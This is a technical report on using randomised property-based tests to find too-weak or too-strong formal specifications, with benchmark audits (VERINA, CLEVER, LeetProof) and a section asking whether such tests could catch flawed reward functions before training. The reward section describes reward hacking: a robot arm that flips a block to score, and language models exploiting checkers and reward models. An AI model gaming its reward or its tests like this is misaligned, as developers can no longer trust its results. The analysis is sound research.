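# Randomised property-based testing of specifications, and whether it can expose flawed training objectives

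## Specifications, training objectives and property-based tests

In property-based testing, a method of checking software, a programmer writes a general statement that should hold, and a tool tries it on many randomly generated inputs. If an input breaks the statement, the tool reports that input as a counterexample. Most people use the method to find mistakes in programs, but it can also find mistakes in formal specifications, which define precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. This can be done before anyone has written a program to satisfy the specification. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, ran random tests on the reference specifications in two published benchmarks and found roughly one in ten defective.

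Developers of AI systems also write something like a specification: the training objective, a quantity that training pushes a model to increase. It is often a numerical reward for good behaviour. A reward can be wrong in much the same way as a specification, by giving high scores to results that nobody wanted. Designers have typically discovered such flaws by watching the trained system. If random tests can expose a flawed specification before a program exists, can they expose a flawed training objective before training starts?

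### What a proof of correctness covers

A specification for a single procedure usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the procedure has to handle, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for those inputs. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R for this, meaning that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes.

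The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, has a conveniently small example, a procedure for the absolute value of an integer:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
```

The word `ensures` marks the postcondition. There is no precondition (which Dafny marks with `requires`), since every integer has an absolute value. The obvious program, which returns −x when x is negative and x otherwise, passes the prover. So does a program that always returns 0. Its proof is valid because the postcondition requires only that y be at least 0, and nothing in it relates y to x. The guide fixes this by adding two clauses, which require y to equal x when x is at least 0 and −x when x is negative. The constant-zero program then fails.

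Preconditions can also be wrong. One of the guide's exercises keeps the full postcondition and changes the program to y := x + 2. This gives the absolute value of x only when x is −1, so adding the precondition x = −1 makes the proof succeed. With y := x + 1, no integer works, and the proof succeeds only with a precondition that no input satisfies. Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, points out that any program then counts as correct, because there are no inputs left to check.

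A specification is too weak if it accepts results nobody wanted, and too strong if it rejects results people did want. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that a prover may certify an incorrect program when the specification is too weak, and that a correct program may fail to pass when it is too strong. A proof doesn't help with either problem, since it only connects the program to the specification. Hoare was careful from the start to say that his techniques apply provided that somebody can describe the user's intentions rigorously. His own worked example is a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and the proof establishes, with no precondition, that the quotient and remainder are correct. But if y is 0, the routine subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because the notation covers only programs that finish, a limitation that Hoare acknowledged.

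A real program can meet its specification and still not do what its users want. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Volunteers have submitted many leftpad programs with formal proofs that the result has the right *number of characters*, but people who use leftpad want the result to take up the right *space on the screen*. A Hebrew letter with several marks counts as several characters but takes up the space of one, so leftpad adds too little padding. Nobody proved the stronger property, and the newsletter gives two reasons why such properties go unproved. Some are too hard to prove (the core Unicode specification runs to 1,243 pages), and some are too hard to express, as there is no obvious formula for "people will see these lines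 as aligned".

Some bugs in verified software are not caused by a wrong specification. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran over 105 million automated tests on lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs. The agent found a crash in a part of the library that had no specification, and a memory error in the Lean language's runtime, which every Lean proof relies on. Testing the existing specifications would have caught neither bug. However, one of lean-zip's main theorems has a common weakness. It establishes that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but taken alone, this is also true of a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged.

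Checking specifications has become more pressing now that language models write code and, increasingly, the specifications and proofs too. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], removing the repeated number entirely. Both readings make reasonable specifications, and a prover can certify a matching program for each, but only the user knows which reading was intended.

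### How a property-based test runs

The method comes from QuickCheck, a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell, which Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, presented with a string of examples. One concerns the function that reverses a list. If you join two lists and reverse the result, you should get the same thing as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order:

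reverse(xs ++ ys) = reverse(ys) ++ reverse(xs)

Here ++ joins two lists, and the equation is the property. A generator supplies random values for xs and ys, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones. By default QuickCheck tries 100 cases and reports success if the equation holds in every one.

Suppose the programmer gets the order wrong and writes reverse(xs) ++ reverse(ys) on the right-hand side. In Claessen and Hughes's sample output, a single test refutes this, with xs = [2] and ys = [−2, 1]. The left side is [1, −2, 2] and the right side is [2, 1, −2].

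Counterexamples are often bigger than they need to be, which makes them hard to learn from. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck with a function that lists smaller values similar to a given one. When a test fails, the tool tries these values to see whether the property still fails, a step programmers now call shrinking. In the example above, it could drop the −2 and find that [2] and [1] already break the false law, since the two sides are [1, 2] and [2, 1]. With only one element in each list, the mistake is easy to see. The tool could also try [2] with the empty list, but the law holds there, so it would stop shrinking in that direction. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, count the shrinker, the property and the generator among the parts that all such tools share.

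The generator deserves the most suspicion. Claessen and Hughes tested the claim that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. QuickCheck throws away random lists that don't meet the claim's precondition, which is that the list is already ordered. The lists it keeps are mostly very short, because a list with at most one element is always ordered and a long random list hardly ever is. In one run of 100 successful tests, 81 inserted a number into a list with at most one element, and a badly broken insertion function could pass all 81.

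Claessen and Hughes had more trouble with unification, the problem of making two symbolic expressions equal by filling in their variables. QuickCheck reported success on every property, but they found that over 95% of the test cases were trivial because one of the two expressions was just a variable. A purpose-built generator reduced the share of trivial cases to 20–25%. They wrote of a "false sense of security" and regarded the lack of any measure of coverage as the tool's major limitation. A hundred passed tests provide evidence about the kind of input the generator produces, but little evidence about other inputs.

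### Testing the specification instead of the program

In the list example, the law was wrong and the function that reverses lists was correct. Mistakes like this are common. Claessen and Hughes observed that the errors they found were divided roughly evenly between the generators, the specifications and the programs. Their unification program had no errors, but its specification did, and getting the specification right was perhaps more work than writing the program. A developer at the trading firm Jane Street also told Goldstein and colleagues that a property sometimes fails because the specification is wrong and the code is fine.

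In these cases, the faulty specification is found as a by-product of testing a program, when a test fails and somebody has to work out whether the program or the specification is wrong. Sergey distinguishes this ordinary use, in which the tester trusts the specification and checks a program against it, from specification testing, which tests the specification itself and doesn't require a program. The tester starts with an input and its desired output, then generates random *outputs*.

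The first version of Abs has only 0 ≤ y as its postcondition. For the input 3, the postcondition correctly accepts the intended answer, 3. But when the tester draws other values for y, the postcondition also accepts 0, 7 and 12. This exposes the flaw before anyone has written the program. Feng and colleagues built a check of this kind into a system for the theorem prover Lean. The check needs an oracle, a source that tells the tester which result is right, and for absolute values anyone can fill that role.

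### Rewards, policies and reward hacking

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to pick an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The designers' wishes affect training only through the reward and the situations they choose to train on.

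In games and robotics, designers often write the reward by hand, as a formula over the state of the game or robot. For mathematics and coding tasks, a program computes the reward by checking a finished answer, for example by running unit tests on the model's code. These two sources overlap, since a handwritten formula is also a small program. The third source is a reward model, used where nobody can write down what makes a response good, which is the leftpad difficulty on a much larger scale. Developers collect people's comparisons between pairs of responses and train a second neural network to predict them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models have exploited both checkers and reward models, as well as a variant in which an AI judge replaces the people.

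*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts an older case in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over instead, which left the bottom face on top and earned the reward. This is an example of reward hacking, which means gaining reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend.

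The flipped block resembles the program that always returns 0, in that both satisfy an incomplete specification. The repair is similar too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, and these requirements resemble extra `ensures` clauses. However, a programmer asked for absolute values is unlikely to write a function that always returns 0, so a weak postcondition may do no harm for years, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

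Wang and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from reward hacking. Here r\*(x, y) is how good output y really is in situation x, and r̃(x, y) is the reward that training uses in its place. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ does not preserve r\*'s ranking of outputs. Reward hacking happens when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r\*. Misspecification is thus a property of the reward alone and exists before training begins. Someone who had placed the red block in random positions and ranked them by reward might well have seen an upside-down block near the top.

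### How comparisons become a reward

Nobody can inspect a reward model as they would a formula about the height of a block, because its content lies in the weights of a large network. Its training data are simple enough: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a person preferred. To get from such records to a numerical score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses A and B into a probability that people prefer A:

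$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3, the difference is 1.2. Since e^−1.2 is about 0.30, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising −ln P for each one. This penalty is about 0.26 if the person chose A and about 1.46 if they chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and, given enough such records, reverses their order. A language model then trains against the reward model's scores, with a second penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the model it started from.

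The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same 77%, so a score has no natural zero, and no particular value marks a response as acceptable. The postcondition 0 ≤ y, by contrast, either accepts or rejects a number, so a tester can expose a flaw in it with one bad output that it accepts. To expose a flaw in a reward model as plainly, the tester needs two responses to the same prompt and a trustworthy judgement about which is better.

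## What makes a specification too weak or too strong

The postcondition 0 ≤ y is too weak for absolute values because it accepts 7 for the input 3. To extend this idea to any task, let O(i) be the set of intended outputs for an input i, and let φ(i, o) be true when the postcondition accepts the output o for that input. Feng and colleagues define both flaws in these terms:

$$\text{too strong: } \varphi(i,o) \text{ is false for some } i \text{ and some } o \in O(i)$$

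$$\text{too weak: } \varphi(i,o) \text{ is true for some } i \text{ and some } o \notin O(i)$$

A single example can show that a postcondition is too weak or too strong, and a postcondition can be both. Suppose a specification of sorting requires the output to have the same length as the input and to be strictly ascending, with no repeats. For the input [2, 1, 2], it is too strong because it rejects the correct output, [1, 2, 2], and too weak because it accepts an incorrect one, [0, 1, 2].

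*Some tests are stronger than others* (Computer Things, 2023) calls one test stronger than another if passing it guarantees passing the other. For example, a test that 1 + 2 equals 3 is stronger than a test that 1 + 2 exceeds 1. "Stronger" compares two statements with each other, while "too strong" compares a specification with what people wanted. Strengthening a weak specification improves it until it starts to reject outputs in O(i).

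### A specification of sorting

Suppose the task is to sort a list of integers into ascending order, and the postcondition requires the output to be ascending and the same length as the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the postcondition accepts the correct output, [1, 2, 3], but also [0, 0, 0], so a program that replaces every number with 0 would pass the prover. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* gives a more plausible attempt, which requires the output to be ascending and to contain every element of the input. This rules out [0, 0, 0] but allows [1, 2, 3, 10], because it doesn't forbid extra elements.

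The usual fix is to require the output to be ascending and a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements, each the same number of times. The list [3, 1, 2] has six permutations, and only [1, 2, 3] is ascending. The clause about length is now redundant, since a permutation has the same length as the input.

Other tasks also need two conditions that are each too weak alone. For finding the largest number in a list, *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives a postcondition that requires only that the result be in the list, so a program could return the smallest number. *SpecRL* (2026) gives one that allows any sufficiently large number, even one not in the list. Language models also make this mistake. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied specifications that models wrote for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. One task was to return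 a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's postcondition required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Verus certified the program even though, for the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the postcondition accepts [9].

A specification could also require the output to equal whatever merge sort, a standard sorting method, produces. On lists of integers this accepts exactly the right outputs, so it is neither too weak nor too strong. But it fixes the method as well as the result, so verifying a program that sorts some other way would require proving that it always agrees with merge sort. In the same post on property-based testing, this counts as a separate flaw, which random tests cannot detect.

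A specification that requires a particular method can also restrict the result. Suppose the task is to sort Ann (30), Bo (25) and Cy (30) by age, and the specification requires merge sort. Merge sort normally keeps people of the same age in their original order, giving Bo, Ann, Cy. If the user cares only about age, the order Bo, Cy, Ann is just as good, but the specification rejects it and is therefore too strong.

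### Preconditions that are too narrow or too wide

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of removing the element at position k from an array of n elements. Positions start at 0, so the right precondition is k < n. The precondition k < n − 1 is too narrow because it leaves out the last element. A program could then do anything when asked to remove that element, and the proof would still succeed. The precondition k < n + 1 is too wide. For an array of five elements, it allows k = 5, and the program must then satisfy the postcondition even though there is nothing to remove.

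MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2021), a reading for a software course, defines a stronger specification as one that fewer programs satisfy. A stronger postcondition makes the specification stronger, but a stronger precondition makes it weaker, because the program has fewer inputs to handle. Calling preconditions narrow or wide instead of strong or weak avoids this confusion. If a precondition is too narrow, the specification is too weak, because programs that fail on inputs the user cares about can still satisfy it.

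A wide precondition can be harmless if the extra inputs have sensible answers. When Feng and colleagues compared 188 specifications from their own system with VERINA's, they found 14 with slightly different preconditions, some of which admitted more inputs, and counted all 14 as valid. Whether a precondition is too narrow also depends on the intended task. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* treats "the list is not empty" as the right precondition for finding a maximum. *SpecRL* criticises the same precondition as too strong, because its example program has well-defined behaviour on an empty array.

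### Specifications that every program satisfies

In the extreme cases, called vacuous specifications, the precondition is always false or the postcondition is always true. An always-false precondition, as in the Dafny exercise with y := x + 1, leaves no inputs to check, and no output can violate an always-true postcondition. Either way there can be no counterexample, so every program passes, including a sorting program that always returns [0].

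Wang and colleagues used Verus to look for vacuous specifications. Among 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with model-written specifications, they found 104 (about 1.5%) with a precondition that was provably always false or a postcondition that was provably always true. In 17 of these cases, the benchmark's reference specification was equivalent to the model's, so it was vacuous too. But when they tested the specifications on concrete inputs and outputs, 1,672 of the 7,081 (23.6%) failed. Most faulty specifications are not vacuous, so a check for vacuity will miss them.

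### Ties, ambiguity and contradiction

A specification that accepts several outputs for one input isn't necessarily too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* uses the example of searching the sorted list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] for the number 20, which appears at positions 1, 2 and 3. If the task is to find the leftmost occurrence, O(i) contains only 1. If any occurrence will do, as in one of MIT's examples, O(i) contains all three positions. The same postcondition can be right for one task and wrong for the other:

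| Postcondition | Task: find the leftmost 20 | Task: find any 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The element at the returned position is 20 | Too weak: accepts 2 and 3 | Right |
| The returned position is the lowest one containing 20 | Right | Too strong: rejects 2 and 3 |

MIT calls a specification underdetermined if it allows several outputs for the same input. This freedom is often deliberate because it lets programmers change how a function works without disrupting its users, but an automatic check can easily mistake it for a flaw. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a probe that tries to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls to a function return the same value. If the proof fails, the probe reports evidence of a weak specification. That is reasonable for sorting integers, but it would raise a false alarm for a search that may return any matching position. Specifications can also be too strong.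 Two of the 188 produced by Feng and colleagues' system imposed unrequested constraints, such as a tie-breaking rule, to make the output unique.

Ambiguity arises earlier, in the description of the task. In Lahiri's example of removing duplicates, the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Until the user chooses, O(i) is unsettled, and nobody can tell whether a specification that accepts only [1, 2, 3, 4] is correct. A specification that accepts both lists is too weak whichever one the user wants. With deliberate freedom, by contrast, the user would be happy with either output.

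A contradictory specification accepts no output for some input it is supposed to cover. For example, if a sorting specification requires a strictly ascending permutation, no output can satisfy it for [2, 1, 2]. This is an extreme case of being too strong if the input has a right answer. If it has none, the fault may instead be a precondition that is too wide. A specification can also be impossible to satisfy without being logically contradictory. MIT gives the example of a specification that requires a function to open a file, which no program can guarantee because it may lack permission. The specification should require only that the function try to open the file, and describe the result if it succeeds.

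### Why weak specifications go unnoticed

A programmer whose correct program fails a specification that is too strong has a reason to look for the mistake, but nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a specification that is too weak, because the proof succeeds. A program that satisfies a specification also satisfies any weaker version of it, meaning one with a narrower precondition or a weaker postcondition.

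Wang and colleagues took programs that Verus had accepted and made the specifications more demanding, without changing the programs or proofs. Verification failed for 729 of 845 candidates with a wider precondition (86%) and for 691 of 948 with a stronger postcondition (73%).

Weak specifications can hide real bugs for a long time. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2013) examined EiffelBase, a library that programmers had used for more than 20 years. One of its functions inserts a list into another at a marked position. The postcondition required the combined list to have the right length and the marker to stay in place, but didn't specify the order of the elements. With the marker before the start of the list f, o, l, d, inserting u, n should have produced "unfold". The function produced "funold", which has the right length. After the researchers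 strengthened the specifications across the library, random testing found twice as many bugs, and the original specifications would have revealed none of the new ones.

The defects that Feng and colleagues found in published benchmarks fit this pattern, as 28 of the 34 were postconditions that were too weak. Twelve of these were in VERINA, even though Ye and colleagues had checked every reference specification against both correct and deliberately wrong outputs. Checking a correct output directly tests whether a specification is too strong. But there are usually far more wrong outputs than correct ones, so a handful of wrong outputs can easily miss those that a weak specification accepts.

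A specification that is too strong can also go unnoticed if the program satisfies the extra requirement. Suppose a program may return any position of 20 in a list, but the specification requires the highest. The prover will accept a program that searches from the end of the list, and all its outputs will satisfy the specification. Wang and colleagues kept 72 strengthened postconditions that Verus still accepted, and their tests caught none of them. The supposedly correct outputs in those tests came from running a reference program, which presumably met the stronger condition too. To expose the flaw, a tester would need a correct output that the reference program doesn't produce.

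### The trouble with "soundness" and "completeness"

Researchers often describe these flaws as failures of soundness or completeness, but they define the two terms differently. Ye and colleagues and *AuXSpec* (2026) call a postcondition sound if every output it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts every right output. Feng and colleagues do the reverse, so their "soundness" failure is a specification that is too strong. Other papers pair completeness with correctness instead of soundness. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores postconditions on both, and an always-true postcondition gets 1.0 for correctness and 0.0 for completeness. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses the same two terms, and reports that GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions for at most 17% of its Python tasks and 43% of its Java tasks.

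For postconditions, the terms compare as follows:

| Source | Not too weak | Not too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues; Wang and colleagues (*VerusEval*); *AuXSpec*; *Verus-SpecGym* | Sound | Complete |
| Feng and colleagues; *SpecRL* | Complete | Sound |
| *Spec-Harness*; *POSTCONDBENCH* | Complete | Correct |

Both conventions make sense. If a specification is a test for outputs, it seems natural to call it sound when only correct outputs pass, and if it describes a program, when it is true of everything the program does.

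Papers also use these terms in opposite ways for preconditions. Ye and colleagues call k < n − 1 unsound because it excludes a valid input, but *Verus-SpecGym* calls a precondition with that fault incomplete. Polikarpova and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it fully determines the result. By that definition, a specification that deliberately allows any position of 20 is incomplete, although nothing is wrong with it. The rest of this report uses "too weak" and "too strong" instead of all these terms.

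The papers also differ in what they compare a specification with. Feng and colleagues' definition uses the intended outputs, *SpecRL* uses the program, and Ye and colleagues use a reference specification. A reference can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 references in their study as suspicious and judged 36 of those likely to be defective. In one case, 11 model-written specifications had failed to match a reference that was missing a guarantee. When Wang and colleagues restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 became equivalent to the reference, so those 10 had looked too strong only because the reference was too weak.

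## How randomised tests check a specification before any program exists

Comparing a specification with a reference works only if a correct reference already exists. An expert could instead read the specification and compare it with what the user wanted. Sergey considers this the most reliable approach, but reading formal specifications fluently takes considerable training. Feng and colleagues' check needs only a few inputs with their correct outputs.

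The check is one stage of LeetProof, a system that tries to turn an English description of a programming task into a program with a proof of correctness. A language model writes a precondition, a postcondition and some test cases, each pairing an input with its expected output. A language model also reviews the specification. Random tests then check the specification for flaws, and if they find one, the model revises it. LeetProof writes a program only after these steps. To do so it uses Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean that combines random testing, automatic solvers for the easier proof steps and Lean's own proof language for the rest.

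The tests run on Plausible, Lean's library for property-based testing. *Testing Theorems, Fully Automatically* (Mittelman, Goldstein and Lampropoulos, 2026) lists similar tools for the provers Rocq, Isabelle and Agda. People mostly use these tools to avoid spending hours trying to prove a false statement. LeetProof uses Plausible to test statements about the specification itself, such as the claim that it accepts only one output.

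### Three checks for each test case

Let ψ(i) be the precondition and, as before, φ(i, o) the postcondition. For a test case with input i and expected output ô, LeetProof checks that:

- the input satisfies the precondition, so ψ(i) is true
- the expected output satisfies the postcondition, so φ(i, ô) is true
- no other output satisfies the postcondition, so φ(i, o) is false for every o ≠ ô

If the precondition check fails, the precondition is too narrow. If the expected-output check fails, the postcondition is too strong. If the uniqueness check fails, the postcondition is too weak. Any of these failures could also mean that the test case itself is wrong. Plausible's counterexample goes back to the language model along with the name of the failed check.

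The precondition and expected-output checks involve no guesswork, since each evaluates a formula on known values. The uniqueness check is harder because there may be infinitely many other outputs, so random generation helps here. None of the checks directly tests for a precondition that is too wide, because every test input is one the program is supposed to handle.

Feng and colleagues' running example is a task that asks whether an array is sorted and then rotated. This means that somebody could have produced it by taking a sorted array and moving some elements from the front to the back. For example, [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] qualifies because it is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] with the 1 and 2 moved to the back, but [2, 1, 3, 4] doesn't qualify. The program returns true or false, and the right postcondition is:

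result = true *if and only if* the array is sorted and rotated

Suppose the language model writes "implies" instead:

result = true *implies* the array is sorted and rotated

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies this postcondition for every array, and a prover would certify it.

Take the test case with input [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] and expected output true. The two postconditions treat the possible outputs as follows:

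| Output | "If and only if" | "Implies" |
|---|---|---|
| true (expected) | Accepts | Accepts |
| false | Rejects | Accepts |

Both versions pass the expected-output check. The uniqueness check then tries the output false, and the faulty version accepts it. False is the only wrong answer here, so the tester finds the flaw immediately.

However, whether the checks expose the flaw depends on the test case. For [2, 1, 3, 4] the expected output is false. The faulty postcondition correctly accepts false and rejects true, so it passes all three checks. LeetProof randomises the outputs in these checks but takes the inputs from the test cases, so if the expected output were false for every array in the test suite, the tests would never expose the flaw, however long they ran.

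### Generating wrong outputs

If the output is a number or a list, the tester can't try every alternative. LeetProof first samples random outputs of the right type. It then makes small changes, called mutations, to the expected output:

| Type of output | Mutations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Flip it | true → false |
| Number or character | Shift it by a small amount; integers can also change sign | 7 → 8 or −7 |
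| Pair | Change one component, or swap the two if they have the same type | (2, 5) → (5, 2) |
| List, array or string | Change, delete or insert an element | [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3, 10] |

Each basic type has a rule for producing a nearby value. Compound types reuse the rules of their parts, so an array of arrays of integers, for example, needs no new code.

Feng and colleagues use mutations because the wrong outputs that a flawed specification accepts often look similar to the right one. For example, given the input [3, 1, 2], the faulty sorting specification that allows extra elements accepts any ascending list that contains 1, 2 and 3. If the tester draws random four-element lists of whole numbers from −10 to 10, the specification accepts only 21 of the 194,481 possible lists, or about one in 9,000. But if the tester mutates the correct output, [1, 2, 3], by inserting a random number at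 a random position, the result is in ascending order at least a quarter of the time. The tester will therefore probably find the flaw within a handful of mutations, but might still miss it after thousands of random lists.

Mutations are less helpful when the accepted wrong outputs are further from the right one. Suppose a specification of sorting requires a permutation of the input but forgets to require ascending order. It accepts [2, 1, 3] when the right output is [1, 2, 3]. The mutations for lists change, delete or insert one element, which always gives a list with different contents, and the specification correctly rejects it. To find the flaw, the tester would need two mutations that together restore the original contents in a different order, or a random sample that happens to be a wrong permutation. Such a sample is more likely when the input is short. For the input [2, 1], about one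 in 441 random two-element lists from the same range is [2, 1], the wrong permutation.

How a statement is written can also affect how well random tests work. Mittelman and colleagues report that QuickChick, the leading tool for Rocq, is very sensitive to the order of a theorem's hypotheses, even though the order makes no logical difference. They developed a method that chooses a good order automatically. In their case studies, it found bugs about as well as tests experts wrote by hand, and sometimes better.

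### Statements that begin with "there exists"

A single counterexample refutes a claim that every value has some property, but random sampling can't refute a claim that at least one value has it, because a value not yet tested might.

Specifications often contain statements that something exists. For example, a specification can define an array as "sorted and rotated" if there is a number k such that moving the first k elements to the back sorts the array. For the array [2, 1, 3, 4], the "if and only if" postcondition should reject the output true. To confirm that it does, the tester must show that no k works.

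k only needs to range from 0 to 3, since moving all four elements restores the original array. The four candidates are [2, 1, 3, 4], [1, 3, 4, 2], [3, 4, 2, 1] and [4, 2, 1, 3]. None is in order, so no suitable k exists and the postcondition rejects true.

Feng and colleagues extended Plausible to do this automatically. It looks for inequalities involving the unknown value, such as k < n, and treats the other side as a possible upper bound. Lean then tries to prove that the bound is correct. If the proof succeeds, Plausible tries every value up to the bound. The proof is necessary because a bound that is too low could exclude the only value that works, and Plausible would wrongly report that none exists.

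The same difficulty can arise in statements that don't mention existence. "If every element is at least 0, the sum is at least 0" is equivalent to "some element is negative, or the sum is at least 0". To find a counterexample, the tester has to check every position in the array to show that no element is negative. Enumeration works well here because positions have an obvious upper limit, but it doesn't work for an unknown value with no such limit. Feng and colleagues present the method as a way to handle common patterns, not as a general solution.

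### Why the uniqueness check assumes one right answer

A test case contains only one member of O(i), the set of intended outputs. The uniqueness check treats every other output as wrong, which is right only if

$$O(i) = \{\hat{o}\}$$

Feng and colleagues argue that many algorithmic problems, including typical exercises from the programming site LeetCode, have only one correct output for each input. A search that may return any position of 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is an exception. If the test case gives 1 as the expected output, the check finds that the specification also accepts 2 and reports a flaw, even though the specification is correct. Tasks with many good answers would constantly produce such false alarms.

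A false alarm can also damage a correct specification. When a check fails, LeetProof's language model revises the specification, and it can easily pass the uniqueness check by adding a tie-breaking rule that nobody requested. The specification would then be too strong, accepting only the lowest position, for example. Feng and colleagues attribute the two unrequested requirements in LeetProof's specifications to a preference for deterministic specifications, which the uniqueness check may well have encouraged.

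### Flaws in two published benchmarks

To see whether these checks find real mistakes, Feng and colleagues ran them on the reference specifications in VERINA and in another Lean benchmark, CLEVER, using the benchmarks' own test cases. For *CLEVER* (2025), Thakur, Lee and colleagues adapted 161 tasks from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises, and wrote every specification by hand. Each one took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, or more than 100 hours in total. They described these specifications as complete and free of loopholes. Ye and colleagues also had at least two team members review each VERINA task, and they turned every correct test case into at least three wrong ones, or one if the output was Boolean.

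In less than a day on a single laptop, the random tests found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. A comparison using an AI prover brought VERINA's total to 16. The problems were as follows:

| Problem | VERINA (189 tasks) | CLEVER (161 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | 12 | 16 |
| Specification wrong in some other way | 4 | 1 (possibly) |
| Bug in the reference program | 0 | 1 |
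| Total | 16 | 18 |

One of the 34 problems was thus a bug in a program, leaving 33 apparent flaws in 350 specifications, or 9.4%. The VERINA team acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 problems found in VERINA and was still reviewing the last one when Feng and colleagues published the results. The CLEVER team acknowledged all 18 found in CLEVER.

It can be unclear which part of a specification is wrong. One VERINA task is to find the exponents in a number's prime factorisation, given the number and a list of primes. Feng and colleagues classified the task's postcondition as incorrect, but a correction to the benchmark changes the precondition to require that the list include every prime that divides the number. Without this requirement, a program could receive the number 6 and the list [2], and no power of 2 equals 6. On this view, the postcondition was reasonable, but the precondition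 allowed too many inputs.

### Testing compared with automated proofs

LeetProof wrote its own specifications for 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks (the other used a data structure that prevented automatic comparison). Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, then tried to prove that each specification was equivalent to the reference, and the researchers inspected the cases where it failed.

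This took about 8 hours, while the random tests found their 13 flaws in 9 minutes. The gap may be partly due to long waiting times for Aristotle, which was free and in high demand. But the proofs led the researchers to three flaws that the tests had missed, and they established that 150 of LeetProof's specifications were equivalent to the references, which no number of tests could do. For finding likely mistakes, though, testing was much faster and didn't require a second specification.

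Feng and colleagues also considered replacing LeetProof's other random tests with attempted proofs. Some of these tests check loop invariants, statements that should remain true each time a loop repeats. For the sorted-and-rotated task, LeetProof's program counts the drops, places where an element is followed by a smaller one, treating the first element as coming after the last. The array qualifies if there is at most one drop. One invariant is that the counter equals the number of drops so far. When the researchers changed "equals" to "is less than", random tests found a counterexample immediately. Attempting proofs instead was impractical even for simple tasks, because it took far more time and computation.

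LeetProof produced fully proved programs for 28 of 50 LeetCode problems, compared with 17 for a simpler system that wrote programs directly in Lean. Both systems started from the same specifications, which LeetProof had already tested, so the difference is evidence for LeetProof's way of writing and proving programs but not for testing specifications.

### An audit of CLEVER

The random tests missed most of the flaws in CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents write their own specifications for all 161 tasks and try to prove them equivalent to the reference specifications. When an agent couldn't do so, it had to argue either that one specification was wrong or that both were reasonable readings of the task. In this audit, 80 of the 161 reference specifications were judged flawed.

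The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding, so these are not just cases of language models disagreeing with human experts. The final verdicts relied on the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The other two agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, did not contribute to the verdicts, but between them they found the reference at fault in 77 of 81 cases (the 80 flawed specifications and one task with a faulty helper function).

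Comparing the two lists by task number shows that Feng and colleagues had flagged only 14 of the 80 flawed specifications, or about one in six. The results varied somewhat by type of flaw (five specifications had two types, so they appear twice in the middle column):

| Type of flaw | Found by the audit | Also flagged by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the task | 21 | 3 |
| "And" used instead of "if … then", or the reverse | 15 | 4 |
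| Missing brackets | 12 | 2 |
| Missing constraint | 8 | 1 |
| Impossible demands on invalid inputs | 7 | 1 |
| Missing edge case | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 18 | 3 |

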